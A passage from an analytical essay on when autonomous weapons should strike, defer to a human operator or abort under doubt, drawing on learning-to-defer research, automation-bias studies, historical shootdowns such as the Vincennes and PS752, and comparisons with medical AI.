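20 × 0.05 × (1 − *p*) + 5 × 0.10 × *p* = 1 − 0.5*p*

For a vehicle with a *p* of 0.60, asking the operator has an expected loss of 0.70, compared with 3 for aborting and 8 for engaging, so the munition should ask. For a vehicle with a *p* of 0.05, asking has an expected loss of 0.975, compared with only 0.25 for aborting. Nearly all such vehicles are civilian, and the operator would wrongly approve a strike on one in 20 of the civilian ones. Ignoring the operator's time, deferring is best when *p* is between about 0.18 and 0.97.

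Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick showed in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) that Mozannar and Sontag's method did not reliably estimate the probability that the human would be right, and proposed a version with more reliable estimates. Jean Alves and colleagues, in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), added limits on how many cases each person could handle and tested the method on fraud detection with simulated analysts.

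Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to medicine with CoDoC, a system that decides whether to rely on a diagnostic model or a clinician. On past data from British breast cancer screening, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

Hospitals have large archives of scans that include a clinician's opinion and a later diagnosis. Armies have few comparable records of cases where an operator judged a drone image and someone later confirmed what it showed. Records from training exercises may also be misleading, because an operator who is right 95% of the time when rested may do much worse at the end of a long shift under fire.

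### Forty referrals an hour

If the munition, or a group of munitions sharing one operator, encounters 200 vehicles an hour and decides 80% of them alone, the operator receives 40 referrals. The operator then has 90 seconds for each, with no breaks. This might be enough time to tell pipes from launch tubes, but hardly enough to consult an intelligence officer about who is using a farm.

The average also doesn't show the queue that forms because referrals arrive in bunches. A convoy, for example, can produce ten within a minute. The table uses a standard queueing model, in which referrals arrive at random and the time needed for each varies widely around an average.

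| Average time to review a referral | Share of the hour the operator is busy | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 75 seconds | 83% | 6 minutes 15 seconds |
| 90 seconds | 100% | Grows without limit |

At 75 seconds per review, the munition waits seven and a half minutes on average for an answer. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in that time. A second operator sharing the same queue would cut the average wait before the review to about 16 seconds. So if a commander plans for operators to be busy nearly all the time, many answers will arrive too late.

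Coverage is also likely to fall when conditions get worse. If cloud reduces it from 80% to 70%, the operator gets 60 referrals an hour and has a minute for each, and the images are harder to read. The overconfident classifiers in Lehmann and colleagues' experiment would instead refer too few of the cloudy images, so the operator's workload would stay manageable but the software would make more mistakes.

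Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that close control of each machine becomes impractical as the number of robots per person rises. They also point to limited bandwidth, delays and unstable signals. Their alternative borrows from mission command, a military practice in which commanders explain their purpose and set an acceptable level of risk, then trust subordinates to act on their own initiative. The munition would then refer fewer cases. But mission command needs subordinates to understand the purpose well enough to notice when an order no longer serves it. Hepworth and colleagues give a mixed answer on whether machines can meet several of its principles.

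### Whether the operator adds a judgment

An operator can receive a referral in good time and still accept whatever the software suggests. Psychologists call this automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias and aversion to AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving an initial answer, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system before making a final choice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people changed their answers also depended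 on how difficult the task was and how competent they were told the adviser was.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results do not show how often soldiers would defer to a machine. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of short training courses, which might give operators just enough knowledge to trust the software too much.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images of people marked as enemies or civilians, then decided from memory whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% in their initial choices to about half in their final ones.

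It may therefore be better not to show operators the software's guess when they review a case it could not decide. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested this with wildlife photographs in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022). People did better when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its prediction. An operator reviewing vehicles could similarly record an opinion of the image before seeing any score. This takes a little longer, but without it the operator may simply approve the software's guess.

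### When nobody answers

The munition has referred a vehicle with a *p* of 0.60, and then the link fails. Should it treat the lack of a reply as permission or as an order to stop?

If the munition loses its link to the operator, it has to abort its attack on this vehicle. It referred the decision because it did not have enough evidence, and losing the link adds none. The same applies when the link works but the operator is too busy to reply. If the munition struck unless someone objected in time, it would attack doubtful vehicles whenever the queue was too long for the operator to reach them.

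Directive 3000.09 leads to a similar result when a weapon cannot complete an engagement as intended, because without a link it can only terminate the engagement. But the directive has no separate rule for lost links, so a munition still operating within its limits does not have to stop merely because its link is lost.

An operator's silence is a different problem if a human has already approved the target. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could continue towards a selected target after losing their data connection, according to Just Security. Losing the link does not weaken the evidence behind the approval, but the operator can no longer cancel the attack. The approval also becomes less reliable over time. After ten seconds the scene will probably look the same, but after 20 minutes a bus may have stopped beside the launcher. Sari cites a Stockholm International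 Peace Research Institute report that treats how long a legal assessment remains valid after activation as an open question. A practical solution is to give each approval an expiry time, which could be shorter on a busy road.

A jammed munition can still engage vehicles that meet the threshold for acting alone, if the law permits, so it has to abort only in the cases that needed a human. This weakens the main objection to stopping, which is that an enemy could defeat every munition with a jammer. Jamming is a serious military problem, and armies are already building weapons that do not depend on a link. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators chose the targets on Russian airfields, but the drones could adjust their flight and continue after losing the radio signal. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U can select and engage targets without an operator. Even so, the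 threat of jamming does not justify striking the vehicle with a *p* of 0.60.

### Silence at Tehran and in Iraq

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. According to the final report by Iran's civil aviation authority, published in 2021, the crew had moved the missile unit and failed to realign it, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees and the departing airliner seemed to be approaching. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The rules required the operator to hold fire if no answer came, but the operator fired anyway, and fired a second missile about 30 seconds later.

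If this account is accurate, the operator broke a sound rule. Software that could not fire without authorization would not have fired, even with the wrong bearings. But Iran had an interest in blaming a junior operator. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was planned, but criticized senior Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open to airliners while their forces were expecting an American attack.

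A defender can also have strong reasons not to wait. An Iranian commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. If it had been a missile, holding fire could have led to deaths. The munition on the rural road is not usually defending anyone from an immediate attack, so the case for stopping it is easier to make.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. According to the British inquiry, the battery had no voice or data link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still in transit, so its operators could not check the track against the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. In the inquiry's view, the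 jet's flight path would probably have changed its classification if they had waited. Suspending the attack might have saved the aircraft even though the operators could not defer the decision to headquarters.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile. *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons, recounts that after the first accident Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case they had to fire. The people involved thought they were preparing to make a decision, but the system was in automatic mode and launched once the launchers were ready.

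Directive 3000.09 now requires interfaces that clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. This addresses the confusion over the launchers. But the 2023 revision also relaxed a requirement for physical control. As Scharre notes, the 2012 version allowed certain defensive weapons to skip senior review only if people were located with them and could shut them down by hand. The new version also exempts weapons that operators supervise over a network. If that link is lost, there may be nobody close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

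The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even rare misclassifications were likely to lead to a friendly aircraft being shot down.

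### Disengaging at any sign of civilians

The fully cautious design, in which the munition disengages at any risk to civilians, needs no link and so depends less on the operator. Sari objects that this design makes the weapon much less useful.

This is truer in some places than in others. Suppose the munition has correctly identified a launcher and now checks for civilians nearby. It detects them 90% of the time when they are present and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when they are not.

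| Place | Launchers with civilians nearby | Launchers the munition still strikes | Share of those strikes with undetected civilians nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty plateau | 2% | 93.3% | 0.2% |
| Rural road | 30% | 69.5% | 4.3% |
| Town | 90% | 18.5% | 48.6% |

On the plateau, the attacker loses almost nothing by following the rule. In the town, the munition gives up more than four-fifths of its targets, and nearly half of those it does strike have civilians close by. The complaint therefore applies to towns, but a munition that relies on this detector should not be used there anyway. The fully cautious design remains useful in the empty places where the ICRC would permit autonomous weapons.

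Deciding what counts as a sign of civilians is harder. Launchers have crews, and a camera that can barely distinguish a launcher from a lorry will not reliably distinguish a soldier from a farmer. If the munition disengages whenever it detects a person, it will spare most launchers whose crews are outside, but if it ignores people standing next to a launcher, it will also ignore a farmer who has stopped to talk to the crew. Designers could limit the rule to clearer signs, such as buses or groups of people some distance from the launcher, but it would then miss some signs of civilians.

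An enemy who learned of the rule could also park launchers beside houses. The Protocol forbids using civilians as shields, but the tactic would work against this munition every time. It would work less reliably against a human commander, who may lawfully attack if expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

As a compromise, a munition with a working link could break off at any sign of civilians and send the images to an operator, who could authorize a new attack after weighing the harm. This keeps the cautious default and returns the hardest judgment to a person, but it also adds to the operator's queue. An operator who already has 40 referrals an hour and needs 75 seconds for each can take only eight more an hour, even without pausing.

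## Who bears the cost of a false abort

On 17 May 1987, the American frigate USS Stark held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached in the Persian Gulf. The jet launched two missiles, which killed 37 sailors. Less than 14 months later, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an Iranian fighter coming to attack them, killing all 290 people on board.

Both ships were in the Gulf because Iran and Iraq, then at war, were attacking merchant shipping. Both captains had authority to fire first in self-defence. Article 57 mainly concerns planned attacks, which these were not, but the captains' decisions involved the same two errors. Members of the Stark's own crew died because it held fire, whereas the Vincennes's mistake killed strangers.

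### The Stark and the Vincennes

The US Navy (2018) released a redacted copy of its inquiry into the attack on the Stark. The ship's radar picked up the jet about 11 minutes before the missiles hit. The officer on watch assumed it would fly past. When an operator asked to send the standard radio warning, the officer answered, "No, wait". Two minutes later the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody noticed for another two minutes. By the time the first warning went out, a missile was already in the air. The Stark never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

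The officer had some reason to expect no attack. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article on the attack, Iraqi jets had flown 330 similar missions against shipping in nine months, and they flew over American warships every day. Shooting at all of them would have been absurd, but a warning took little effort. Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had radioed an Iraqi jet at 39 miles, turned to bring its weapons to bear and put a missile on the launcher. That jet never turned towards the ship. The Stark's crew needed to check sooner, which they could have done without lowering their threshold for firing.

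The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that also served military aircraft. An operator wrongly linked a military identification signal to the airliner, and the crew labelled it an F-14 fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds from learning of the aircraft to deciding to fire. He had announced that he would engage at 20 miles, but he held off while the crew repeated their warnings. In the last half-minute, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's system showed the aircraft climbing throughout, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on that system alone.

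The same inquiry lists the Stark among 16 factors behind the decision. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that commanders had received revised rules after the Stark, which emphasized that they did not have to be shot at before responding. But the Stark's rules had already stated that the navy did not intend to absorb a first attack. Stars and Stripes (1988) also reported that the two ships operated "under essentially the same rules", so the revision probably changed the emphasis more than the content.

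Memories of the Stark cannot fully explain Rogers's mistake, because David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides about 18 miles away, had the same memories and judged the same aircraft correctly. In a U.S. Naval Institute article on the Vincennes, Carlson recalled dismissing the aircraft as a threat because it was slow, climbing and emitting no radar signals, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. The comparison is imperfect because Carlson was not in a gunfight, but Rogers had partly created his own difficulties. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, notes that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, against standing orders.

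The attack on the Stark seems to have made firing easier to justify without making it inevitable. It also affected how officers handled doubt. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", so Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. This reverses the doubt rule by treating an unidentified aircraft as an enemy until proven otherwise.

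### What a missed launcher costs

On the rural road, the loss from a false abort has so far been a single figure, 5. That figure combines harm to several groups of people:

- The attacker's troops may die if the launcher later fires at them.
- Civilians whom those troops are defending may die if it fires at a town.
- The whole campaign may suffer, because someone has to find the launcher again and the fighting may last longer.
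- Civilians near the launcher may die later, if the attacker returns with a cruder weapon.

A false abort does less harm if the attacker gets another chance to strike the launcher, whereas killing the farmer by mistake can't be undone. If the attacker later destroys 60% of the launchers that escape, before they have done any harm, the average loss from a false abort falls from 5 to 2. The threshold for engaging then rises from 0.80 to 0.91.

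Aborting can also endanger civilians if the commander then uses a cruder weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that an autonomous weapon may be the most discriminate one available for destroying enemy armour in an area. In the invented campaign, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 spares eight civilian vehicles and lets 12 more launchers escape. If the commander then destroys those 12 with artillery, the higher threshold increases the total number of civilian vehicles destroyed if the shells hit more than two for every three launchers. At one for one, the artillery would destroy 12 civilian vehicles, four more than the higher threshold spared.

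An abort may lead to an artillery strike instead, which is a reason to consider the whole campaign when choosing a threshold. But a commander can abuse this argument to justify striking probable lorries by threatening to shell the road otherwise. That threat should not justify the strike, because shelling the road is a separate decision for which the commander must also verify targets and minimize incidental harm.

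### People with no say in the threshold

The people who set the threshold usually belong to the side that suffers from false aborts. They know the troops whom an escaped launcher might hit, and they answer to a government that will have to explain the losses. False engagements harm the farmers on the road, who do not know that a threshold exists.

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose that a forum of many interested parties should decide how much risk from these weapons is tolerable. They admit that defining the community the forum would represent is difficult. They also borrow the concept of "risk appetite", the amount of risk that an organization or person will take to pursue their own objectives. That concept fits a company investing its own money better than a commander whose risks fall on other people.

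A forum could consider general limits in peacetime, such as a minimum threshold or a ban on attacks on certain roads, but no forum will consult the farmers before a particular mission. For them, the doubt rule partly substitutes for a vote, because it limits what the attacker may do to them no matter how much the attacker values destroying a launcher.

Payment afterwards is also a poor substitute. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died. Iran had brought a case in an international court, but most farmers have no government able to do that against a superpower.

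### How much risk soldiers should accept

Much of the harm from a false abort is added danger to soldiers, so the threshold depends partly on how much risk they should accept to protect civilians. In 2005 articles on the ethics of fighting terrorism, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed an influential ranking of whom a state should protect first. They placed its own soldiers below its civilians and below other uninvolved people under its effective control, but above uninvolved people outside its control.

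The political philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer criticized this ranking in 2009. The blog South Jerusalem (2009) quoted both sides. Kasher and Yadlin had written that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform" and that terrorists who operate among civilians are responsible for the resulting encounter. Margalit and Walzer replied that putting "our" soldiers ahead of "their" civilians erodes the distinction between combatants and noncombatants.

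They instead proposed a test that imagines the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah seizing an Israeli kibbutz and varies who the civilians inside are. In their view, the most harm Israel would accept to its own citizens should also be the limit for foreigners. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* calls this the as-if thesis and traces the long debate that followed.

Part of that debate concerned effective control. Margalit and Walzer replied to Kasher, Yadlin and colleagues that an army does not control the territory it is attacking, or it would not need to attack. Hezbollah would control the captured kibbutz, yet Israeli soldiers would surely take risks to save the people there. This is a strong objection to making control decisive, although Kasher and Yadlin could answer that citizenship is a separate reason for taking risks. Margalit and Walzer conceded to Avineri, Sternhell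 and colleagues that a state may favour its own citizens in matters such as health care and education.

Another objection, raised in a letter in the New York Review of Books, is that most Israeli soldiers are conscripts, who have not accepted death as an occupational risk. Conscription is a good reason for a state to be careful with its soldiers' lives, but a weaker reason to move the danger onto farmers, who did not volunteer either and have no weapons or armour. An enemy launcher's crew may also be conscripts, and nobody suggests that this protects them from attack.

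The two sides were still arguing years later. Walzer (2016) wrote that the extra risk Kasher and Yadlin would require of soldiers in such conditions was "precisely zero". Kasher and Yadlin (2016) responded in the same journal issue and clarified parts of their doctrine.

The threshold depends on how this dispute is resolved. Suppose each escaped launcher will kill one soldier and each mistaken strike will kill one farmer. If the two lives count equally, the munition should strike when *p* is above 0.50. If the farmer's life counts twice as much, because soldiers are supposed to bear more of the danger, the threshold rises to 0.67. If the soldier's life counts twice as much, it falls to 0.33, and the munition may strike vehicles that are probably civilian.

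None of these authors proposed such weights, and their dispute was mainly about harm to civilians near a known enemy. Kasher and Yadlin did not claim that soldiers may attack people who are probably civilians. A floor of 0.50 would therefore fit their ranking, and the disagreement would be about how far above it to set the threshold. The law does not settle this, because it lets attackers consider the safety of their troops, as Britain and France stressed in their statements, but does not specify how much weight to give it.

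The as-if test is useful here even to someone who doubts it as a general principle. A commander who sets the threshold at 0.80 could ask whether destroying one civilian lorry for every four launchers in the least certain strikes would be acceptable if the lorry drivers were compatriots. If not, the commander probably gave too little weight to civilian lives when choosing the threshold.

### The contact-zone proposal

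The governments that negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s faced a version of this dispute. They rejected a proposal to lift the presumption of civilian use for objects in "contact zones", where the forward troops of the two sides meet, if the security of the armed forces required it.

Supporters of the front-line exception cited the danger to soldiers and pointed out that armies usually turn buildings on the front line into defensive positions. The danger is a reason to accept more doubt. The usual military use of these buildings is evidence, and using it requires no exception to the rule. If soldiers occupy nine out of ten houses along a trench line, a house there is more likely to be a military objective, and an attacker can take this into account while still checking the particular house.

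Opponents feared that any exception would expose too many civilian objects. Contact zones move, and civilians often cannot leave before the front reaches them. An attacker can also create a contact zone by advancing, much as Rogers brought his ship closer to the Iranian gunboats.

The drafters did move some of the danger onto protected aircraft elsewhere in the treaty. Under Article 26, medical aircraft that enter certain parts of a contact zone without an agreement between the two sides do so at their own risk, although troops must still respect the aircraft once they recognize them as medical. The drafters could have written a similar front-line rule for houses and schools, but they chose not to.

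The contact-zone exception would have had little relevance to the munition on the rural road anyway, because the exception was meant to protect soldiers who might die if they hesitated in front of a house whose status was in doubt. Delaying the munition's attack puts no crew at risk.

### Whether an unmanned weapon can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, built a broader argument on this difference. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because a robot does not need to protect itself when it is unsure of a target. Its commander can let it be fired on before it shoots, or accept losing it.

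The argument works well at a checkpoint. Suppose a car with three people inside fails to stop. If it carries a bomb, it will kill the three soldiers at the barrier. If bombers' lives are ignored and all others count equally, the soldiers should fire only if a bomb is more likely than not. If a machine guards the barrier alone, a false abort destroys only the machine, so the probability of a bomb needed to justify firing rises close to 1.

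But the machine may be defending people. If ten soldiers are asleep within range of the bomb, the same calculation gives a threshold of 3/13, or about 0.23, with a machine at the barrier, and 3/16, or about 0.19, with the three soldiers there instead. Arkin's argument removes only the guard's life from the harm a false abort could do. The better solution is to move the machine further up the road, where a bomb would not reach the sleeping soldiers. An army can do this much more readily with a machine than with a person.

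The argument does not directly change the rural road case. The loss of 5 comes from what the launcher will do later, so it is just as great when the weapon has no crew. It never included the munition's survival, because the munition destroys itself whenever it strikes. The drone crew that killed Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul were also in no danger. They fired because they believed they were protecting people at the airport.

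Arkin's argument is more convincing as a reason to look again at a target. During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, NATO pilots generally flew above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, and the ICTY committee thought the crews at Djakovica could have benefited from examining the convoy from lower down. Flying lower would have put the pilots at risk, but when a munition flies lower, only the munition is at risk.

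If removing the crew reduces the loss from a second look from 4 to 1 and the other losses stay the same, the attacker should look again at any vehicle with a *p* between 0.20 and 0.95, instead of striking once *p* reaches 0.80. The farmers benefit because a second look now carries a smaller loss, even though a launcher is worth as much as before.

An army might not pass this benefit on. If the machines are expensive or scarce, commanders will want to protect them and may give a robot nearly the same permission to defend itself as a soldier has. The law allows commanders to consider the loss of a scarce weapon, but counting that loss as heavily as a life would be hard to justify.

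### Hunting and last-ditch defence

A munition searching for launchers can often pass up a doubtful target, but a ship with a missile seconds away cannot. It seems reasonable to give them different thresholds. The calculation supports this, but it justifies less leeway for the ship than its captain might expect.

Wrongly holding fire killed 37 sailors in 1987, and wrongly firing killed 290 people in 1988. If those are the expected death tolls and every life counts equally, a ship should fire at a possible airliner only when *p* is above 290/(290 + 37), or about 0.89. A successful attack could have killed far more than 37 sailors. If it would kill 290, the threshold falls to 0.50. If the ship also has a gun that stops 80% of incoming missiles, holding fire against an attacker would kill 58 sailors on average instead of 290, and the threshold rises to 0.83.

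A layered defence allows more caution in the outer layer. A last-ditch weapon such as the Phalanx can have a low threshold for firing. Very few civilian objects fly at a ship the way a missile does, so speed and course are strong evidence of an attack. A missile that shoots down aircraft many miles away needs a much higher threshold, because much of what its operators see could also come from an airliner.

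Waiting would mean relying on an imperfect gun, and the sailors may object to that. The risk of waiting also depends on what the aircraft might be carrying. According to the US Department of Defense, an F-14 would have had to come within two miles of the Vincennes to drop ordinary bombs, but Maverick missiles have a range of up to 13 miles. Rogers could have waited about another minute if he had feared only bombs.

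A commander could also describe almost any hunting mission as defensive, because a launcher might fire at troops next week. A lower threshold for defence should require evidence of an imminent attack and apply only to the object that appears to be making it.

### Incentives

The attacker decides how much a missed launcher matters and so controls the threshold. If a commander raises the value of a launcher from 5 to 20, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.50 with no change in the evidence. The commander may sincerely believe in the higher value, especially after losing soldiers to rockets. A reviewer could ask commanders to record the value before launch, then compare it with what they spend or risk to destroy launchers by other means.

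Concern for their careers may also push captains toward firing. The Navy reprimanded the Stark's captain and the officer on watch. The Vincennes inquiry recommended no discipline. A regional commander decided to issue one officer a private letter of censure, but the defense secretary ordered it withdrawn. Cox records that Rogers later received a medal for his tour of duty. The Stark reprimands were as much for being unprepared as for holding fire, but another captain could easily have concluded that shooting was safer for his career.

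An enemy that learns which signs make a weapon abort has a reason to imitate them. An attacker who worries about this can end up ignoring every sign of civilian status. Flight 655 was inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but Crowe gave both facts little weight because a hostile aircraft might use a corridor or code as a disguise.

That reasoning goes too far if it leaves an airliner with no way to show what it is. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre in the region in one week that July. Even if a disguised attacker had copied the civilian code perfectly, it would have been one aircraft among a great many real airliners, so the code was still good evidence that an aircraft was civilian. The gunfight and the aircraft's course towards the ship were reasons to check further.

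The inquiry also proposed putting the burden on civilians. It recommended telling Iran that American forces would presume aircraft flying to or from Iran over the Gulf were harmless only if they flew above 25,000 feet, with a separate arrangement for helicopters and small aircraft. Flight 655, on a half-hour trip, had an assigned altitude of 14,000 feet. The regional commander rejected the proposal because officials were already handling the matter through international aviation channels.

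States can protect a threshold from some exploitation by keeping its value and the detailed signs secret, while publishing the general duty to hold fire when in doubt. They still need to show the settings to legal reviewers and change the signs when an enemy copies them. They should try better sensors and a narrower search area before lowering the threshold for every lorry on the road.

False aborts also differ in who notices them. When a false abort lets an attack hit a ship, the victims are the ship's own sailors, and the navy investigates. When a munition wrongly aborts an attack on a launcher on a remote road, the launcher drives away and nobody complains. If the launcher kills soldiers a week later, an investigator may never connect the two events. Correct aborts are even less visible, because a farmer who gets home safely does not know that a weapon aborted an attack on him.

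A military that counts only known mistakes will misjudge its munitions. It may think an overcautious munition is nearly perfect, or conclude after one launcher's notorious escape that the threshold for attacking is far too high. To judge better, it could save the images from every abort and have analysts examine a random sample. They could not identify every vehicle, but they could estimate how many launchers were spared and whether the aborts that spared civilians were justified by the images.

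### When caution protects some people more than others

A higher threshold may also protect some civilians much better than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Erik Jones and colleagues tested classifiers on five image and text datasets and let them decline the cases in which they had least confidence. Average accuracy on the remaining cases improved, but the gap between groups often widened, and for some groups accuracy fell.

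This tends to happen when a classifier relies on a misleading clue. In one of the datasets, the photographs usually show water birds against water and land birds against land. A classifier can learn to use the background, then confidently mislabel a water bird in a forest. Rejecting low-confidence cases does not remove this mistake, because the classifier's confidence in the wrong label is high.

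Something similar could happen on the rural road if most training images of launchers show them on dirt tracks. The table gives invented results for 200 civilian lorries, half on paved roads and half on dirt tracks. A wrong answer means the software calls a lorry a launcher.

| | Wrong answers on paved roads | Wrong answers on dirt tracks | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software answers every time | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 45 of 200 (22.5%) |
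| Software answers only when confident | 1 of 80 (1%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 21 of 120 (17.5%) |

The overall error rate falls while the rate on dirt tracks rises. For a weapon, the number of mistaken strikes matters as well as the rate. The munition holds fire when it abstains, so raising the threshold cannot make it strike more lorries anywhere. In the example, mistaken strikes fall from 40 to 20 on dirt tracks and from five to one on paved roads. Drivers on dirt tracks therefore benefit proportionally less from the caution and suffer almost all of the remaining harm.

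Jones and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how confidence is distributed, a group's accuracy without abstention determines whether abstention helps that group. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group without abstention, abstention improved the results for all groups. For the munition, this means collecting more images of lorries on dirt tracks before adjusting the threshold.

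Later methods changed how the classifier abstains. In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (2021), Joshua Lee and colleagues trained models so that a score would mean the same thing for each group, aiming to improve every group's results as the model answered fewer cases. In *Classification with Abstention but without Disparities* (2021), Nicolas Schreuder and Evgenii Chzhen proposed a way to adjust an existing classifier while controlling how often it abstains for each group.

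These methods require developers to know which groups matter and to have enough examples of each. A developer may think of dirt tracks but not of lorries with home-made cabs, which might be common only in one poor district. Equal abstention rates would also be the wrong goal if the images from one road are much worse. The munition should abstain more often on that road, even though more launchers will escape. If the enemy notices and moves its launchers onto the dirt tracks, the commander will be under pressure to lower the threshold where the software is least reliable.

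## Whether the rule suits autonomous systems that are not weapons

Medical software, driverless cars and AI agents also have to act on uncertain information. The rule "in doubt, hold back" suits attacks because of features that other activities may lack, so it may not suit these systems.

### The four conditions

Sparing a doubtful vehicle on the rural road is reasonable for four reasons:

- Nobody can undo a strike.
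- The farmer has not agreed to the risk.
- Holding back usually leaves the farmer safe.
- The munition can often learn more before it acts.

Irreversibility makes a mistaken strike worse, which raises the threshold. The chance of a second look raises it further, from 0.80 to 0.95 in the earlier example. Consent is not part of that calculation, but it helps to justify a floor, because the farmer, unlike people who volunteer for a risk, had no chance to decide what benefit would make it worthwhile.

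The rule favours aborting under doubt because holding back is safe for the people who might be attacked. If sparing a lorry also endangered its driver, a presumption in the driver's favour would not settle what the munition should do.

| | Attack on a vehicle | Reading a scan | Driving | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo a mistake? | No | Sometimes | Not after a serious collision | Depends on backups |
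| Have the people at risk agreed to it? | No | Usually | Only the passengers | Only the user |
| Is holding back safe for them? | Usually | Only if someone else reads the scan | Often not | Usually |
| Is more information available? | Often | Usually | Only for a few seconds | Usually, by asking |

### Reading medical scans

A program that looks for cancer can make the same two kinds of error as the munition, but both harm the patient. A false alarm leads to worry and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed cancer keeps growing. Presuming that patients are healthy when the diagnosis is in doubt would therefore protect some and harm others. Hospitals instead need the program to pass doubtful scans to a clinician by default.

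CoDoC, the 2023 system that chooses between a diagnostic model and a clinician, was an early attempt to measure the drawbacks of this default. For each past case, its developers used the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the eventual diagnosis. From these, CoDoC learned the ranges of scores in which the clinician was more reliable. It did not need the scan, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product without access to the product's inner workings.

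The 25% fall in false positives in the British breast screening data was relative to the standard procedure, in which two clinicians read each scan and a third settles disagreements. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the five commercial models in the study. But both results came from old records, in which clinicians had read scans as part of their normal work. Clinicians who receive only the difficult cases might read them differently.

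A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a related arrangement on about 106,000 women. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI support and 5.0 in the comparison group, and the AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings. The false-positive rate was 1.5% with AI support and 1.4% without it. The software never cleared a woman by itself, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

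Deferring to a human can also make results worse. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* combined eight studies that compared software and clinicians on the same patients. Pancreatitis is an inflammation that can look similar to cancer. The software correctly identified 88% of the cancers and 88% of the pancreatitis cases, while the clinicians identified 77% and 80%. At those rates, among 1,000 patients, half of them with cancer, the software would miss 60 cancers and raise 60 false alarms, and the clinicians would miss 115 and raise 100.

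The size of the gap is uncertain because the eight studies used different kinds of scan and clinicians with different levels of experience. But mammography studies found a gap in the same direction. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index* cites six studies that in effect measured how often a reader would rate a scan with cancer as more suspicious than one without it. The figure was 87% for software working alone and 81% for radiologists.

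These averages do not show whether clinicians or the model do better on the doubtful scans, the comparison that matters for learning to defer. A hospital can find out, because biopsies and later check-ups eventually reveal most mistakes. It can therefore base its decision to defer to a clinician on measured results, and should reconsider that decision as the results change.

### Braking for nothing

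A car's software cannot simply decline to act. If it cannot classify the shape ahead as a pedestrian or a shadow, continuing may kill a pedestrian, and braking hard may injure a cyclist behind.

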